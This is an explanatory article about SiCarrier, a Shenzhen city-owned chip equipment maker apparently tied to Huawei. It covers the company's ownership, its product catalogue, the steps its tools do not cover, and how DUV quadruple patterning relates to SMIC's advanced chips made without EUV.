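# SiCarrier, the Huawei-linked chip equipment maker in Shenzhen

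## What is SiCarrier, and how is it tied to Shenzhen and Huawei?

Shenzhen SiCarrier Technologies (新凯来, Xinkailai) is a Chinese company that develops machines for making and inspecting computer chips. It is owned by the Shenzhen city government and works closely with Huawei, the Shenzhen electronics company that designs the Ascend AI chips. SiCarrier kept a low profile in its first years and became widely known only in March 2025, when it presented about 30 machines at Semicon China, a trade fair in Shanghai. The US Commerce Department had already added it to the Entity List in December 2024, which means companies may not sell it controlled goods without a licence.

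### How factories make chips, and whose machines they use

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Each layer begins with deposition, in which a machine lays down a thin film, such as an insulator or a metal. The fab then coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical. In lithography, a machine called a scanner projects a pattern of light onto this coating. A developing fluid then washes away part of the coating, leaving a stencil. In the next step, called etch, a machine removes the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. The fab strips off the remaining coating, cleans the wafer and starts the next layer. An advanced chip goes through dozens of these cycles.

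Between these steps, furnaces heat the wafer, and polishers flatten it so that the next pattern prints sharply. Metrology tools measure the width and thickness of the structures, and inspection tools detect particles and defects, because a fault in an early layer can ruin the layers above it. The industry calls all these machines front-end equipment, as opposed to the equipment that later cuts out the chips and packages them.

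A handful of foreign companies dominate the chip equipment business. ASML of the Netherlands leads in the best deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners, which use light with a wavelength of 193nm. It is also the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners, which use 13.5nm light and print finer patterns. Applied Materials and Lam Research of the United States and Tokyo Electron of Japan are major suppliers of deposition and etch tools. KLA, also American, is a major supplier of metrology and inspection tools. A supply chain executive quoted in Nikkei's *Can China build its own ASML?* said that most Chinese production lines still ran on scanners from ASML or from Nikon of Japan.

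Chinese toolmakers have done better outside lithography, though from a low base. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that China's share of the deposition equipment market rose from 2% in 2019 to 7% in 2024. The consultancy TechInsights estimated that Chinese machines made up 11.3% of China's spending on wafer fabrication equipment in 2024, a figure that Pan, Zhu and colleagues cited in a Reuters report of May 2025. The leading domestic firms are Naura and AMEC. AMEC was founded in 2004, 17 years before SiCarrier. By June 2026 it had more than 8,800 process chambers at work on over 220 production lines, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026).

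Huawei wanted Chinese chipmaking machines because of US export controls. On 15 May 2019 the United States announced that it was blacklisting Huawei and 70 subsidiaries, and the controls later cut Huawei off from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry (a company that makes chips designed by other firms). Huawei then needed a foundry in China. But Chinese foundries buy their machines from American, Dutch and Japanese companies, whose governments could stop those sales too, so Huawei had to replace the toolmakers as well as TSMC. Huawei called this its "spare tire" plan, according to Kharon, a sanctions research firm. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry at Tufts University, told Kharon that Huawei is big enough to fund start-ups and then serve as their main customer.

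Shenzhen, where Huawei has its headquarters, set up an investment company called Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group (重投集团 for short) in the same month as the blacklisting. TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, describes the group as a direct response to the blacklisting, meant mainly to build a supply chain for Huawei. In the group's 2021 annual report (*2021年度报告*), its chairman instead traced its origin to regional development policy and a reform of state companies, and listed "chokepoint" technologies that foreigners could withhold among its targets. The founding month fits TrendForce's account, but most of the money came later. The group's total assets rose from 9.7 billion yuan at the end of 2021 to 38.9 billion a year later.

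### Founding and ownership

The name SiCarrier covers at least two companies, which is the most likely reason sources disagree about its age. Shenzhen SiCarrier Technologies, the parent of Shenzhen SiCarrier Industrial Machines, was founded in August 2021, according to a March 2025 Nikkei Asia article as summarized on SemiWiki, a chip industry forum. 东方财富网's *实探2026湾芯展* (2026), a National Business Daily report carried by the financial portal Eastmoney, gives June 2022 as the founding date of "新凯来", the short name both companies share. Since the parent already existed by then, the later date almost certainly belongs to Industrial Machines. 刘 (2026), in *新凯来将亮相2026湾芯展 半导体装备赛道再引关注*, a Shenzhen News report, named Industrial Machines as the exhibitor at an October 2026 trade fair but gave the parent's founding year, 2021.

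Technologies has a registered capital (the sum its owners have pledged to pay in) of 1.5 billion yuan, or a little over $200 million, according to National Business Daily, which used a commercial database of company records. The same data lists a holding company, Shenzhen Shenxinheng Technology Investment, as the sole owner of Technologies, and Shenzhen's State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, the regulator that holds the city's companies, as the ultimate owner. Shenzhen News and others place Major Industry Investment Group between the holding company and the regulator. 重投集团's *2022 年度报告* (2023), the group's annual report for 2022, shows that the regulator owns all of the group.

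SiCarrier does not appear in that annual report, however. The group listed among its successes a Shenzhen subsidiary of SMIC (China's largest foundry), a power chip line of China Resources Microelectronics and several other projects, but none of the chipmakers that the press usually connects with Huawei. The group's accounts also suggest that it did not control a large toolmaker. Consolidated accounts normally include the figures of the companies a parent controls, but the group's showed 2022 revenue of 40 million yuan, administrative costs of 70 million yuan and a blank line for research expenses. The group did hold 23.1 billion yuan of equity stakes, up from 6 billion a year earlier, in an accounting category for holdings without control or significant influence, but it did not itemise them. SiCarrier may have been among those stakes or may have come under the group later, but the report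 does not contain enough information to tell.

Shenzhen still owned all of the parent company in October 2026, although Reuters had reported in May 2025 that the city wanted to sell about a quarter of one SiCarrier unit to outside investors.

No reliable headcount exists for SiCarrier. An unnamed person in the Nikkei Asia article said that some of its projects involve hundreds of workers and others thousands of engineers. Tom's Hardware's *China's SiCarrier challenges U.S. and EU with full-spectrum of chipmaking equipment* lists research centres in Shanghai, Beijing, Xi'an, Wuhan, Chengdu, Hangzhou and abroad, which at least fits a workforce in the thousands.

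### Who runs the company

The senior people who speak publicly for SiCarrier run product lines. In *China’s new chip tool champion SiCarrier offers self-reliance hope amid US restrictions*, a South China Morning Post report from the Shanghai fair, Chen (2025) identified Du Lijun as president of the process equipment product line, which covers the machines that alter the wafer. Some profiles instead call him president of the company. Li Zhoujian holds the same rank for metrology and inspection. National Business Daily named Yu Hai as the legal representative, the person who can sign on a company's behalf under Chinese law, but did not say which SiCarrier company he represents.

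Sources give two names for SiCarrier's top technical post, and one of them, Dai Jun, is very probably wrong. TrendForce's *Decoding SiCarrier* (2025), citing the Chinese newspaper Securities Times, called Dai the "technology chief" and said he was also a supervisor of Big Fund II, the national chip investment fund, and a board member of SMIC. The 2022 annual report of Major Industry Investment Group lists a Dai Jun with matching outside posts as its chairman, general manager and Communist Party secretary. He has a doctorate in business administration and rose through the city's state-assets regulator, and his SMIC seat is on the board of its Shenzhen subsidiary. He therefore represents the investor and is not an engineer. The error may have come from translation. The Chinese name of SiCarrier Technologies contains the word for "technology", so "head of SiCarrier Technologies" could easily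 have become "SiCarrier's technology head".

The other name is Chen Dong. TrendForce's *China's SiCarrier's Bold Roadmap* (2025), published four days later, called him chief technology officer, citing the Taiwanese news site anue, and repeated the line about Dai Jun a few paragraphs further down. Chen Dong is the better candidate, but only because the case for Dai Jun fails. The company has not publicly confirmed either man.

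### The evidence for a Huawei connection

Unnamed industry executives told Reuters in 2025 that SiCarrier grew out of a Huawei unit that made semiconductor tools. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2025) also refers to the company's Huawei "tech roots". Neither company has published anything that identifies the unit or describes a transfer. An ordinary sale or spin-off might have left evidence of a former shareholding or a purchase agreement, but none has come to light. The known links are the movement of people, patents and engineering work, which would be equally consistent with a team moving to a new city-owned employer or with SiCarrier being a close supplier.

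Much of the detail comes from a December 2023 Bloomberg investigation of the network of chip companies around Huawei. Bloomberg found that SiCarrier dealt mainly with Huawei's central research arm, 2012 Laboratories, that the two exchanged staff and patents, and that SiCarrier hired engineers to work directly on Huawei's projects.

Accounts of a patent transfer between Huawei and SiCarrier disagree about its direction. One says Huawei transferred about a dozen patents to SiCarrier, including designs for data centres and ways of soundproofing electronic machines. TrendForce says SiCarrier transferred more than a dozen to Huawei. The subject matter makes the first account more likely, because data centres are part of Huawei's business and a new maker of chip tools would have had little reason to design one. A patent transfer is good evidence of a formal dealing between the two companies. But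 these patents give little support to the theory that SiCarrier inherited a Huawei toolmaking unit, because soundproofing has little to do with etch or deposition.

The evidence on staff is broader, though most of it comes from anonymous sources. One source told Pan and colleagues that Huawei had seconded several people to SiCarrier from HiSilicon, its chip design arm. According to All About Industries, a German trade site, several senior engineers moved to SiCarrier from Huawei or SMIC, and one of them sits on SMIC's supervisory boards. The site credits Nikkei Asia for the detail about the boards, which seems to refer to Dai Jun again and should carry little weight. Secondment matters more than recruitment because a company that lends staff expects to benefit from their work, whereas any start-up might hire from a large local employer.

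Li Zhoujian is the only named case. Chen reported in the South China Morning Post in March 2025 that Li, the head of SiCarrier's metrology and inspection line, was a Huawei veteran and still a member of Huawei's Representatives' Commission, which acts for the employees who hold Huawei's shares. He therefore held a position inside Huawei's ownership structure while he was promoting SiCarrier's machines. This does not prove that Huawei directs SiCarrier, but it is hard to explain if the two companies merely do business with each other.

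One of Nikkei Asia's sources said that SiCarrier's projects closely follow Huawei's needs and requests, and that the two companies work together to find out what goes wrong when new machines enter a production process. Toolmakers everywhere develop equipment with the fabs that will use it, so some of this collaboration is normal. But Huawei's role as the fab is unusual because it is nominally a chip designer, not a manufacturer.

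Commentators also often note that SiCarrier shares an investor, Major Industry Investment Group, with PengXinWei, a chip manufacturer, and SwaySure, a memory maker, both of which the press links to Huawei. This is weak evidence on its own, since the group also invested in SMIC's Shenzhen plant and China Resources Microelectronics, which nobody considers Huawei fronts. Claims about the companies themselves strengthen it somewhat. An insider told Korean media that the industry regards all of them as being under Huawei, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper. In August 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies and so has an interest in the matter, alleged that Huawei was receiving about $30 billion from the Chinese state and Shenzhen to build a "shadow" manufacturing network, according to Asia Business Daily's *Huawei, Receiving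 40 Trillion KRW in Chinese Government Support*. In July 2026, *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) described a plan by Huawei, SwaySure and the government for a memory plant in Shenzhen.

DIGITIMES, summarising Bloomberg's findings, also wrote that Huawei and the city's group had both invested in these firms, including SiCarrier. This conflicts with company data from October 2026, which list the city as the sole owner of SiCarrier Technologies. Huawei may have invested earlier or by another route, or DIGITIMES may have grouped the two investors' companies into one list.

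Neither Huawei nor SiCarrier responded to the speculation in March 2025. Two months later, Huawei told Reuters that it was not affiliated with SiCarrier, while SiCarrier and the Shenzhen government did not respond. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article, notes in its account of the SwaySure reports that Huawei also denies running chip plants behind state-owned fronts.

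Company data support Huawei's denial if "affiliated" means owning shares, but the denial is not credible if the word covers working relationships. Shenzhen can supply the capital and appoint the board while Huawei decides what the machines have to do. The city can carry years of losses to support its largest technology company and its own chip industry, and Huawei gets a toolmaker that responds to its needs without having to own one. Until December 2024, Huawei had a further reason not to own shares, since American suppliers could deal more easily with a city-owned company that was not on the US Entity List than with a Huawei subsidiary. Nikkei's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* describes a similar approach in Jiangyin, near Shanghai, where a team of Huawei engineers went to turn SJ Semiconductor, a little-known supplier, into a serious competitor in chip packaging.

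## What do SiCarrier's machines do, and which steps are missing?

SiCarrier made its debut at SEMICON China, a trade fair held by the chip equipment industry association SEMI on 26–28 March 2025. Stewart Randall, the consultant who wrote TechNode's *Semicon China 2025 the rise of SiCarrier* (2025), thought he had never seen a busier stand at any trade fair, and more than 1,000 people seemed to crowd around it during the company's press conference. But the stand had no real machines, according to All About Industries' *ASML is gradually getting competition in China*, so most of what outsiders know about the tools comes from a sales brochure.

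Chinese news reports generally counted 31 tools in six classes. *新凯来携四类产品亮相，半导体设备国产化再上新台阶* (Chen and Xu, 2025), a research note from the broker Ping An Securities, gives the fullest public summary of the brochure. It lists 30 models, of which 17 are process machines and 13 measure or test the wafer. The model numbers also have gaps. There is a Wuyishan 1, 3 and 5 but no 2 or 4, and no Changbaishan 2. SiCarrier may have machines it has not announced, or it may just not number them consecutively.

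### The process machines

SiCarrier names its tools after Chinese mountains ("shan" means mountain), with a different mountain for each type of process machine. The table lists the six families and their main foreign rivals. The last column is CSET's estimate of Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales in 2024.

| Family | Job | Main foreign rivals | Chinese share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emeishan | Epitaxy: growing new crystal on the wafer | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | No figure |
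| Sanqingshan | Rapid heating | Applied Materials | No figure |
| Wuyishan | Etch | Lam Research, Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | 11% (dry etch) |
| Putuoshan | Physical vapour deposition | Applied Materials | 10% |
| Changbaishan | Chemical vapour deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research | 7% |
| Alishan | Atomic layer deposition | ASM International, Tokyo Electron | Under 1% |

TrendForce named ASML as a leader in atomic layer deposition, but this is almost certainly a slip for ASM International, another Dutch company.

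The three deposition families differ in how they build a film. Putuoshan machines knock atoms off a block of metal and onto the wafer, which works well on flat surfaces but poorly in deep, narrow holes. Changbaishan machines feed in gases that react on the wafer and leave a solid film. Alishan machines also use gases, but one at a time. The first gas sticks to the surface until it forms a single layer, the machine flushes out the rest, and a second gas reacts with that layer. Each cycle adds roughly one layer of atoms, so the fab can control the thickness to about 0.1nm, and the film also covers the side walls of holes, as Tongji University's *Atomic layer deposition* explains. A working Alishan would probably matter more to China than any other process machine in the table, since Chinese firms sold almost no tools of this type in 2024.

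The Wuyishan etchers also work in three ways. Wuyishan 1 makes a plasma (an electrically charged gas) between two plates and is meant for etching insulators such as silicon oxide. Wuyishan 3 makes its plasma with a coil and is meant for silicon and metals. Wuyishan 5 uses radicals, uncharged reactive fragments that can remove one material while barely touching the one next to it.

SiCarrier also has Chinese competitors in most of these families. In epitaxy, for example, AMEC had a machine in customer trials by the time of its 2024 results, according to Yicai Global's *Decoding the debut of the new Kailai SEMICON* (2025).

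### Following one transistor through the tools

A transistor is a switch. Current flows from a source to a drain through a channel, and a voltage on the gate turns the current on or off. In a fin transistor, the channel is a thin upright ridge of silicon, and the gate wraps over three sides of it. Chen and Xu list the intended uses of nearly every process machine, and their list shows which steps in making a fin transistor SiCarrier hopes to cover.

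**Fin etch.** Earlier lithography and etch steps have shaped a tough film on the wafer into narrow lines. Wuyishan 3 drives ions straight down to remove the silicon between the lines, leaving rows of fins. The fab then fills the gaps with oxide, polishes the surface flat and etches the oxide back until the fins stick out. At around this stage, the fab also shoots ions into the silicon to set its electrical properties, and Sanqingshan 3 heats the wafer to repair the damage.

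**Source and drain.** The fab lays a strip of silicon across the fins as a placeholder, called a dummy gate, because the metals of the final gate would not hold up well in the hottest steps. Wuyishan 5 cuts away the fin on either side of the strip. Emeishan 1 then heats the wafer at low pressure and feeds in gases containing silicon, germanium and boron, which grow a source and a drain of boron-doped silicon-germanium crystal on the exposed silicon. The boron supplies positive charge carriers. Germanium atoms are larger than silicon atoms, so the new crystal squeezes the channel, which makes the carriers move through it faster. For transistors that use negative carriers, Emeishan 2 grows silicon with phosphorus instead.

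**Spike annealing** moves the remaining boron atoms into positions in the crystal where they help current flow. Sanqingshan 2 heats the wafer very fast and lets it cool at once, so the atoms have time to settle into place but not to drift into the channel. A magnetically levitated lift raises and lowers the wafer to keep its exposure to the heat short.

**Dummy gate removal.** The fab covers the wafer with an insulator and polishes it until the top of the dummy gate shows. Wuyishan 5 then removes the dummy gate but not the walls around it, leaving an empty trench with the bare fin running across it.

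**Metal gate.** The final gate is a stack of very thin films inside this trench. It starts with an insulator, usually silicon oxide under hafnium oxide. Sanqingshan 1 can grow thin silicon oxide, but Chen and Xu do not list hafnium oxide among the films that SiCarrier's machines deposit. Alishan 3 adds a protective cap, then metals such as titanium nitride that set the voltage at which the transistor switches, and finally tungsten to fill the trench. The fab then polishes off the excess material to finish the gate.

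**Contacts** are the metal plugs that connect a transistor to the wiring above it. Wuyishan 1 etches holes through the insulator down to the source and drain. Putuoshan 2 coats the bottom of each hole with titanium, which reacts with the silicon when heated to form a compound that conducts well. Changbaishan 3 then fills the holes with tungsten or cobalt.

**Copper wiring.** Wuyishan 1 cuts trenches and connecting holes into a fresh layer of insulator. Putuoshan 3 lines them with tantalum and tantalum nitride, which stop copper from leaking out, and then with a thin coat of copper. In the usual process, an electroplating machine fills the rest with copper, and a polisher removes everything above the trenches, leaving separate copper wires. The fab repeats this for each level of wiring.

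Emeishan 3, also in the catalogue, can grow the alternating layers of different crystals that fabs need for gate-all-around transistors, the design that follows fin transistors.

### Measuring and inspection

Yuelushan, the bright-field inspection tool, shines deep ultraviolet light on the wafer and forms an image from the reflection. Software then checks the image for broken lines, lines that touch, scratches and leftover material. Danxiashan, the dark-field tool, shines a laser on the wafer and collects only the light that scatters to the sides, so a particle shows up as a bright spot on a dark background. A related machine, Penglaishan, checks wafers that have no pattern yet.

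Tianmenshan measures overlay, which is how accurately one layer of the pattern lines up with the layer below. If a contact hole misses the source, the transistor will not work. One version compares marks in an image, and the other calculates the error from how two stacked gratings diffract light.

The three Chibishan machines use X-rays to measure a film's composition, thickness and crystal quality. A fab could use them to check the silicon-germanium in a transistor's source and drain. Yimengshan is an atomic force microscope, which moves a very fine needle over the surface and records the height at each point. SiCarrier also sells three electrical testers. Tom's Hardware noted that these are mostly for power semiconductors, the chips that control large currents in cars and chargers, so they have little to do with advanced processors.

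Moganshan inspects blank masks. A mask is the plate that holds the pattern a scanner projects, and a blank is the plate before the pattern is written on it. A flaw in a mask can repeat in every chip the fab prints with it.

A new brochure that SiCarrier handed out at a Shenzhen trade fair in October 2026 lists two more machines, according to Eastmoney's *2026湾芯展参展企业数量同比增长66%至上千家 新凯来公开两款新设备* (2026), a report from the news site Jiemian. Liupanshan inspects masks that already carry a pattern, which is harder than inspecting blanks because the machine has to distinguish defects from the intended pattern. Jinggangshan inspects wafers with several electron beams at once, because a single beam would take far too long to cover a wafer. Electrons can show finer detail than light and can reveal faulty electrical connections. Staff at the stand told Jiemian that SiCarrier had released every product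 in the brochure, though this does not necessarily mean that customers have them.

These measuring tools may be more important to China than the etchers. Chinese firms held 4.34% of the metrology market in 2023, up from 0.61% in 2019, according to Zhang (2025) on the technology site TMTPost. In December 2024, AMEC told investors that inspection and metrology made up about 11% of the front-end equipment market and that China had yet to make a breakthrough in electron-beam inspection, Yicai Global reported. AMEC had a reason to stress this gap because it was planning its own electron-beam tools. Jinggangshan would help fill the gap if it works as described.

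Inspection machines are hard for China to make domestically, partly because few companies in the world can make the parts. The machine has to find defects that are often smaller than the wavelength of the light, across a whole wafer, without slowing production. This takes an intense light source, a large and nearly perfect lens, and fast detectors with very little noise. SiCarrier says the light source in Yuelushan, the lens in Danxiashan and the detector in Penglaishan are its own work. The software is also difficult because it has to separate harmful defects from harmless variation, and engineers tune it on wafers from real production lines. KLA has had access to such wafers for decades, while a newcomer first has to persuade fabs to let it in. SiCarrier has made a start, since TechInsights found that it had already sold some of its measuring tools to leading Chinese fabs.

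### What the catalogue leaves out

The most obvious gap is lithography. The press has often linked SiCarrier to scanner projects, but as of October 2025 the company had never officially acknowledged a lithography product, according to EEFocus' *新凯来,不止光刻机* (2025). A year later, National Business Daily found no model of a scanner on SiCarrier's stand in Shenzhen. In March 2026, TrendForce's *Naura Reportedly Unveils Hybrid Bonding Tool at SEMICON China* (2026) mistakenly called the machines named after mountains a lithography series, though none of them prints a pattern.

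A toolmaker can do very well without scanners. Applied Materials, the foreign company whose range most resembles SiCarrier's, lists none in its online product library. The library does include machines for ion implantation (shooting charged atoms into the silicon), polishing and copper plating, but none of these appear in Chen and Xu's summary of SiCarrier's brochure, and neither do machines for wet cleaning. The fab in the transistor example would have to buy all of these machines elsewhere.

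A fab could probably buy polishing and cleaning machines from other Chinese companies. CSET found that China's share of the world market for polishers rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, nearly all of it from one company, Hwatsing. Toubao Research Institute, cited by Yicai Global, counts cleaning among the steps where Chinese suppliers are strong. But it ranks ion implantation among the weakest, along with lithography, metrology and the coating and developing of photoresist (the light-sensitive film used in lithography). SiCarrier's lack of an implanter is therefore a bigger problem than its lack of a polisher for anyone who hopes to equip a fab with only Chinese tools.

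It is unclear whether SiCarrier makes a resist coating machine. Shenzhen Development and Reform Commission's *SZ firm makes impressive debut at semiconductor fair* (2025), a Shenzhen Daily article on a city government website, reports that the company has a new coating and developing tool for nodes of 14nm and below. An April 2025 China Business News article on Yicai Global has a very similar passage, attributed to unnamed analysts. Neither article names a model, and Chen and Xu list no such machine. It could explain why they count 30 tools while the press reports 31. More likely, both articles drew on the same mistaken source, since SiCarrier would have had every reason to include a coater in its brochure.

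### How far to trust the brochure

The brochure describes performance almost entirely in words. Chen and Xu's summary is full of terms such as "high uniformity" and "high sensitivity", and most of its figures describe the machines' construction, such as the six chambers an etcher can have or the ten in Putuoshan 3. It gives no figures for three things a chipmaker would want to know: how many wafers a machine handles in an hour, how much the film thickness varies across a wafer and how many particles the machine adds. EEFocus wrote that the Wuyishan series was ten times as precise as existing platforms, but did not say which platforms or what it meant by precision.

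The brochure also does not tie the machines to particular nodes; those numbers come from Chinese media. TrendForce, citing the news portal Sina, linked the Changbaishan machines to nodes from 28nm to 5nm and the Alishan machines to nodes below 5nm. But the China Business News article gives the same numbers as the nodes where the industry in general uses these types of deposition, so they do not show that a SiCarrier machine has worked at 5nm.

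A SiCarrier employee told Randall that the company's etcher was similar to Applied Materials' Sym3 and took 6 to 12 months to deliver, which seemed to Randall faster than usual. But he also wrote that many questions remained about how well the machines performed. Chen Qi, an industry insider, told China Business News that a press conference at a fair is meaningless because customers judge machines in their own laboratories and test lines.

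SiCarrier advertised its products as "100 per cent domestically controllable", Chen reported in the South China Morning Post. According to China Business News, this meant that SiCarrier had developed all core components itself or obtained them from "strategic partners". The company did not name the partners or define "core", so ordinary valves, pumps and chips could still be foreign. In Chen and Xu's summary, the claim of Chinese control covers only certain parts, such as the core components of the epitaxy machines and the radio-frequency power systems of the etchers. No outsider has published a list of the parts in a SiCarrier machine.

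### The subsidiaries and the 2026 fairs

Two subsidiaries make products that do not process wafers. Long Sight (万里眼) makes electronic test instruments. In 2025 it launched an oscilloscope (a device that shows how an electrical signal changes over time) that can measure signals of up to 90GHz. Shenzhen News wrote that this raised the performance of Chinese oscilloscopes by 500%. In September 2026 Long Sight added three instruments, including a tester for very fast data networks. These products would be at least as useful to Huawei's network equipment business as to a chip factory.

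Qiyunfang (启云方) sells two programs for designing electronic hardware. TrendForce, citing the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily, reported that more than 20,000 engineers had used the software and that company tests showed it could bring products to market 40% sooner. According to EEFocus, SiCarrier moved into design software in 2023. An unknown supplier would be unlikely to gain that many users in about three years unless a very large employer had adopted its programs. Huawei is the obvious candidate, though TrendForce did not name any customers.

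Both subsidiaries attended SEMICON China in March 2026, but SiCarrier itself unexpectedly stayed away. TrendForce gave no reason for its absence. SiCarrier exhibited again at a trade fair in Shenzhen that October, where National Business Daily again found small models of some machines and a display much like the previous year's.

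## Can SiCarrier help China make advanced chips without EUV lithography?

SiCarrier can probably help, because its catalogue includes several of the machines a fab needs to make very fine patterns with DUV scanners. Its role in building Chinese scanners is much less clear.

### The limit on a single exposure

The finest pattern that a scanner can print in one exposure depends on its light and its lens:

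half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / NA

Pitch is the distance from a point on one line to the same point on the next, and half-pitch is half that. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus onto the wafer, and a wider cone gives finer detail. The best DUV scanners are immersion scanners, which keep a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. The water allows an NA of 1.35, whereas a lens in air cannot exceed 1. The last term, k1, covers everything else that affects the print, such as the photoresist, the mask and the angle of the illumination. It cannot fall below 0.25 for evenly spaced lines in one exposure, and 0.28 is a realistic figure for production.

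With 193nm light, a k1 of 0.28 and an NA of 1.35, the half-pitch is 0.28 × 193 / 1.35, or about 40nm, so the pitch is about 80nm. At the same k1, an EUV scanner with 13.5nm light and an NA of 0.33 would reach a pitch of about 23nm, though fabs usually print somewhat coarser lines.

### How quadruple patterning works

A fab can get below 80nm by exposing the wafer twice and placing the second set of lines between the lines of the first. But if the two exposures are slightly out of line, the gaps come out uneven. Siemens' *Comparing multi-patterning at 5nm* gives this alignment problem as the reason chipmakers turned to self-aligned methods. In self-aligned quadruple patterning, or SAQP, the scanner prints one set of lines, and thin films on the sides of those lines fix the position of all the others. Starting from a pitch of 80nm, it could work like this:

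1. The scanner prints lines at a pitch of 80nm. The fab etches them into a temporary layer and trims each line to a width of 30nm.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines with a film 10nm thick. An etcher then removes the film from all flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall, called a spacer, on both sides of every line.
3. Another etch removes the temporary lines but not the spacers. There are now two spacers for every printed line, at a pitch of 40nm.
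4. The fab coats these spacers with a second 10nm film, etches it in the same way and removes the first spacers. The second spacers have a pitch of 20nm.
5. An etcher uses the second spacers as a stencil and transfers their pattern into the material below.
6. The scanner prints one or more further patterns that mark where to cut the lines. The fab needs these cuts because spacers form closed loops around the lines they grew on, while a circuit needs separate pieces.

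### SiCarrier's patent

Bloomberg's *Huawei Tests Brute-Force Method for Making More Advanced Chips* (2024) reported on patent filings for this technique by Huawei and SiCarrier. SiCarrier obtained its patent in late 2023. According to the Bloomberg text posted on SemiWiki, the filing describes a way to reach some of the technical thresholds of 5nm chips with DUV machines, at lower cost and without EUV. Asia Times (2024), also citing Bloomberg, wrote that SiCarrier filed in September 2021, but the company had been founded only a month earlier, so the date may be that of Huawei's separate application.

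*SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique*, by a lithography specialist named Chen, is the fullest public explanation of the patent, CN117080054A. It found that the method differs from ordinary quadruple patterning in the order of its steps. The fab cuts the first spacers right after removing the temporary lines, before it adds the second spacers. It then fills the trenches between the second spacers with another material and uses a further mask to mark where this filling should block the final etch. The layer needs only three masks: one for the original lines, one for the cuts and one for the blocks. This count holds only if chip designers keep the breaks in the lines far enough apart.

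Chen's example is a layer of wires with a pitch of 28nm, about what is expected at the 5nm node. Since each printed line becomes four, the scanner need only print at a pitch of 112nm, well within its limit. The dimensions are therefore plausible, but they do not show that SiCarrier or anyone else has a working 5nm process. A patent examiner checks whether a method is new and inventive, not how many good chips it yields. The patent also covers only how to pattern lines, and a foundry would still have to develop the transistors, contacts and wiring and make them work together. SMIC seems to be doing its own work on patterning. Chen reported in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* that SMIC filed an application in October 2024 for a different method based on quadruple patterning.

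Quadruple patterning predates SiCarrier, even in China. *Characterization and decomposition of self-aligned quadruple patterning friendly layout* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2012) examined which chip layouts suited the technique. Colburn, Kanakasabapathy and colleagues patented a version for IBM, *Self-aligned quadruple patterning process* (2017), and Shanghai Integrated Circuit R&D Center filed a Chinese patent application, *Manufacturing method of self-aligned quadruple graph* (2020). According to Bits&Chips, a Dutch technology magazine, the technique was popular in the 2010s, and Intel ran into trouble using it to mass-produce 10nm chips.

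The South China Morning Post linked SiCarrier's patent to the 7nm-class chip in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, which surprised Western governments in 2023, and TrendForce repeated the link. The chip's dimensions give this claim little support. SMIC made the chip on its N+2 process, and measurements published by the research firm SemiAnalysis imply that the chip's tightest wires have a pitch of about 40nm. Double patterning, which stops after the first set of spacers, can produce that pitch from lines printed at 80nm. TechPowerUp's *Huawei and SMIC Prepare Quadruple Semiconductor Patterning for 5 nm Production* (2024) also describes double patterning as the most likely method. SMIC may have used quadruple patterning for the chip's fins, which are often closer together than the wires, but the ordinary version of that technique would have been enough.

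### More work for other machines

Quadruple patterning shifts much of the work from the scanner to the kinds of machines SiCarrier sells. The example above needs two very even films, several etches and precise overlay measurement. SiCarrier's catalogue includes deposition, etch and overlay machines but no scanner, so the company has a commercial reason to develop the method, whether or not its own patent is ever used in a factory.

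The thickness of the films has to be accurate because it sets the spacing of the lines. In the example, all the final gaps should be 10nm wide, but if the first film is 1nm too thick, they come out at 8, 10 or 11nm. Atomic layer deposition is the best way to avoid such errors. The cuts are also hard to place. A cut 20nm wide, centred on a 10nm line, can be off by only 5nm before it leaves part of the line standing or touches the line next to it.

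Making advanced chips without EUV requires more masks and therefore more hours on scanners, which China is already short of. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* cites a comparison in which a 7nm process needs about 19 multiple-patterning masks with DUV alone and about 10 with both DUV and EUV. According to eeNews Europe, Intel, Samsung and TSMC use EUV because it is the cheapest option at high volume, despite the price of the machines.

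Each added step can also ruin the wafer. Suppose a process needs 40 extra steps and each succeeds 99.9% of the time. About 96% of the product survives them (0.999^40 ≈ 0.961). At 99.5% per step, only 82% survives. Real defects are not this simple, but the example shows why a new toolmaker's machines have to be almost as reliable as the foreign ones they replace.

### What SMIC has achieved without EUV

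The best evidence of what China can do with DUV is the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone chip. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (TechInsights, 2025) established that SMIC made it on N+3, an improved version of its 7nm-class technology. SemiAnalysis then cut the chip open and measured its layers. The table gives the results from *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), with the patterning method that fits each pitch.

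| Layer | Pitch | Method that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Fins | About 32nm | Quadruple patterning, from lines printed at 128nm |
| Lowest wires (M0) | 32.5nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Second level (M1) | 38nm | Double patterning |
| Third level (M2) | 40nm | Double patterning |
| Fifth to seventh levels (M4–M6) | 80–82nm | Single exposure |

The figures agree well with the formula. The 80nm layers are at the limit for one exposure. To make wires at a 38nm pitch by double patterning, SMIC would have to print lines at a 76nm pitch, which requires a k1 of about 0.27, close to the minimum of 0.25.

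SMIC fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre on N+3, slightly more than the 108 million on TSMC's N6, which uses EUV. TSMC's 5nm process is still well ahead, at roughly 138 million by the same measure. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could match that density with another process, but it would probably have to use quadruple patterning on more of the wiring. They expect this to be harder than the step from N+2 to N+3.

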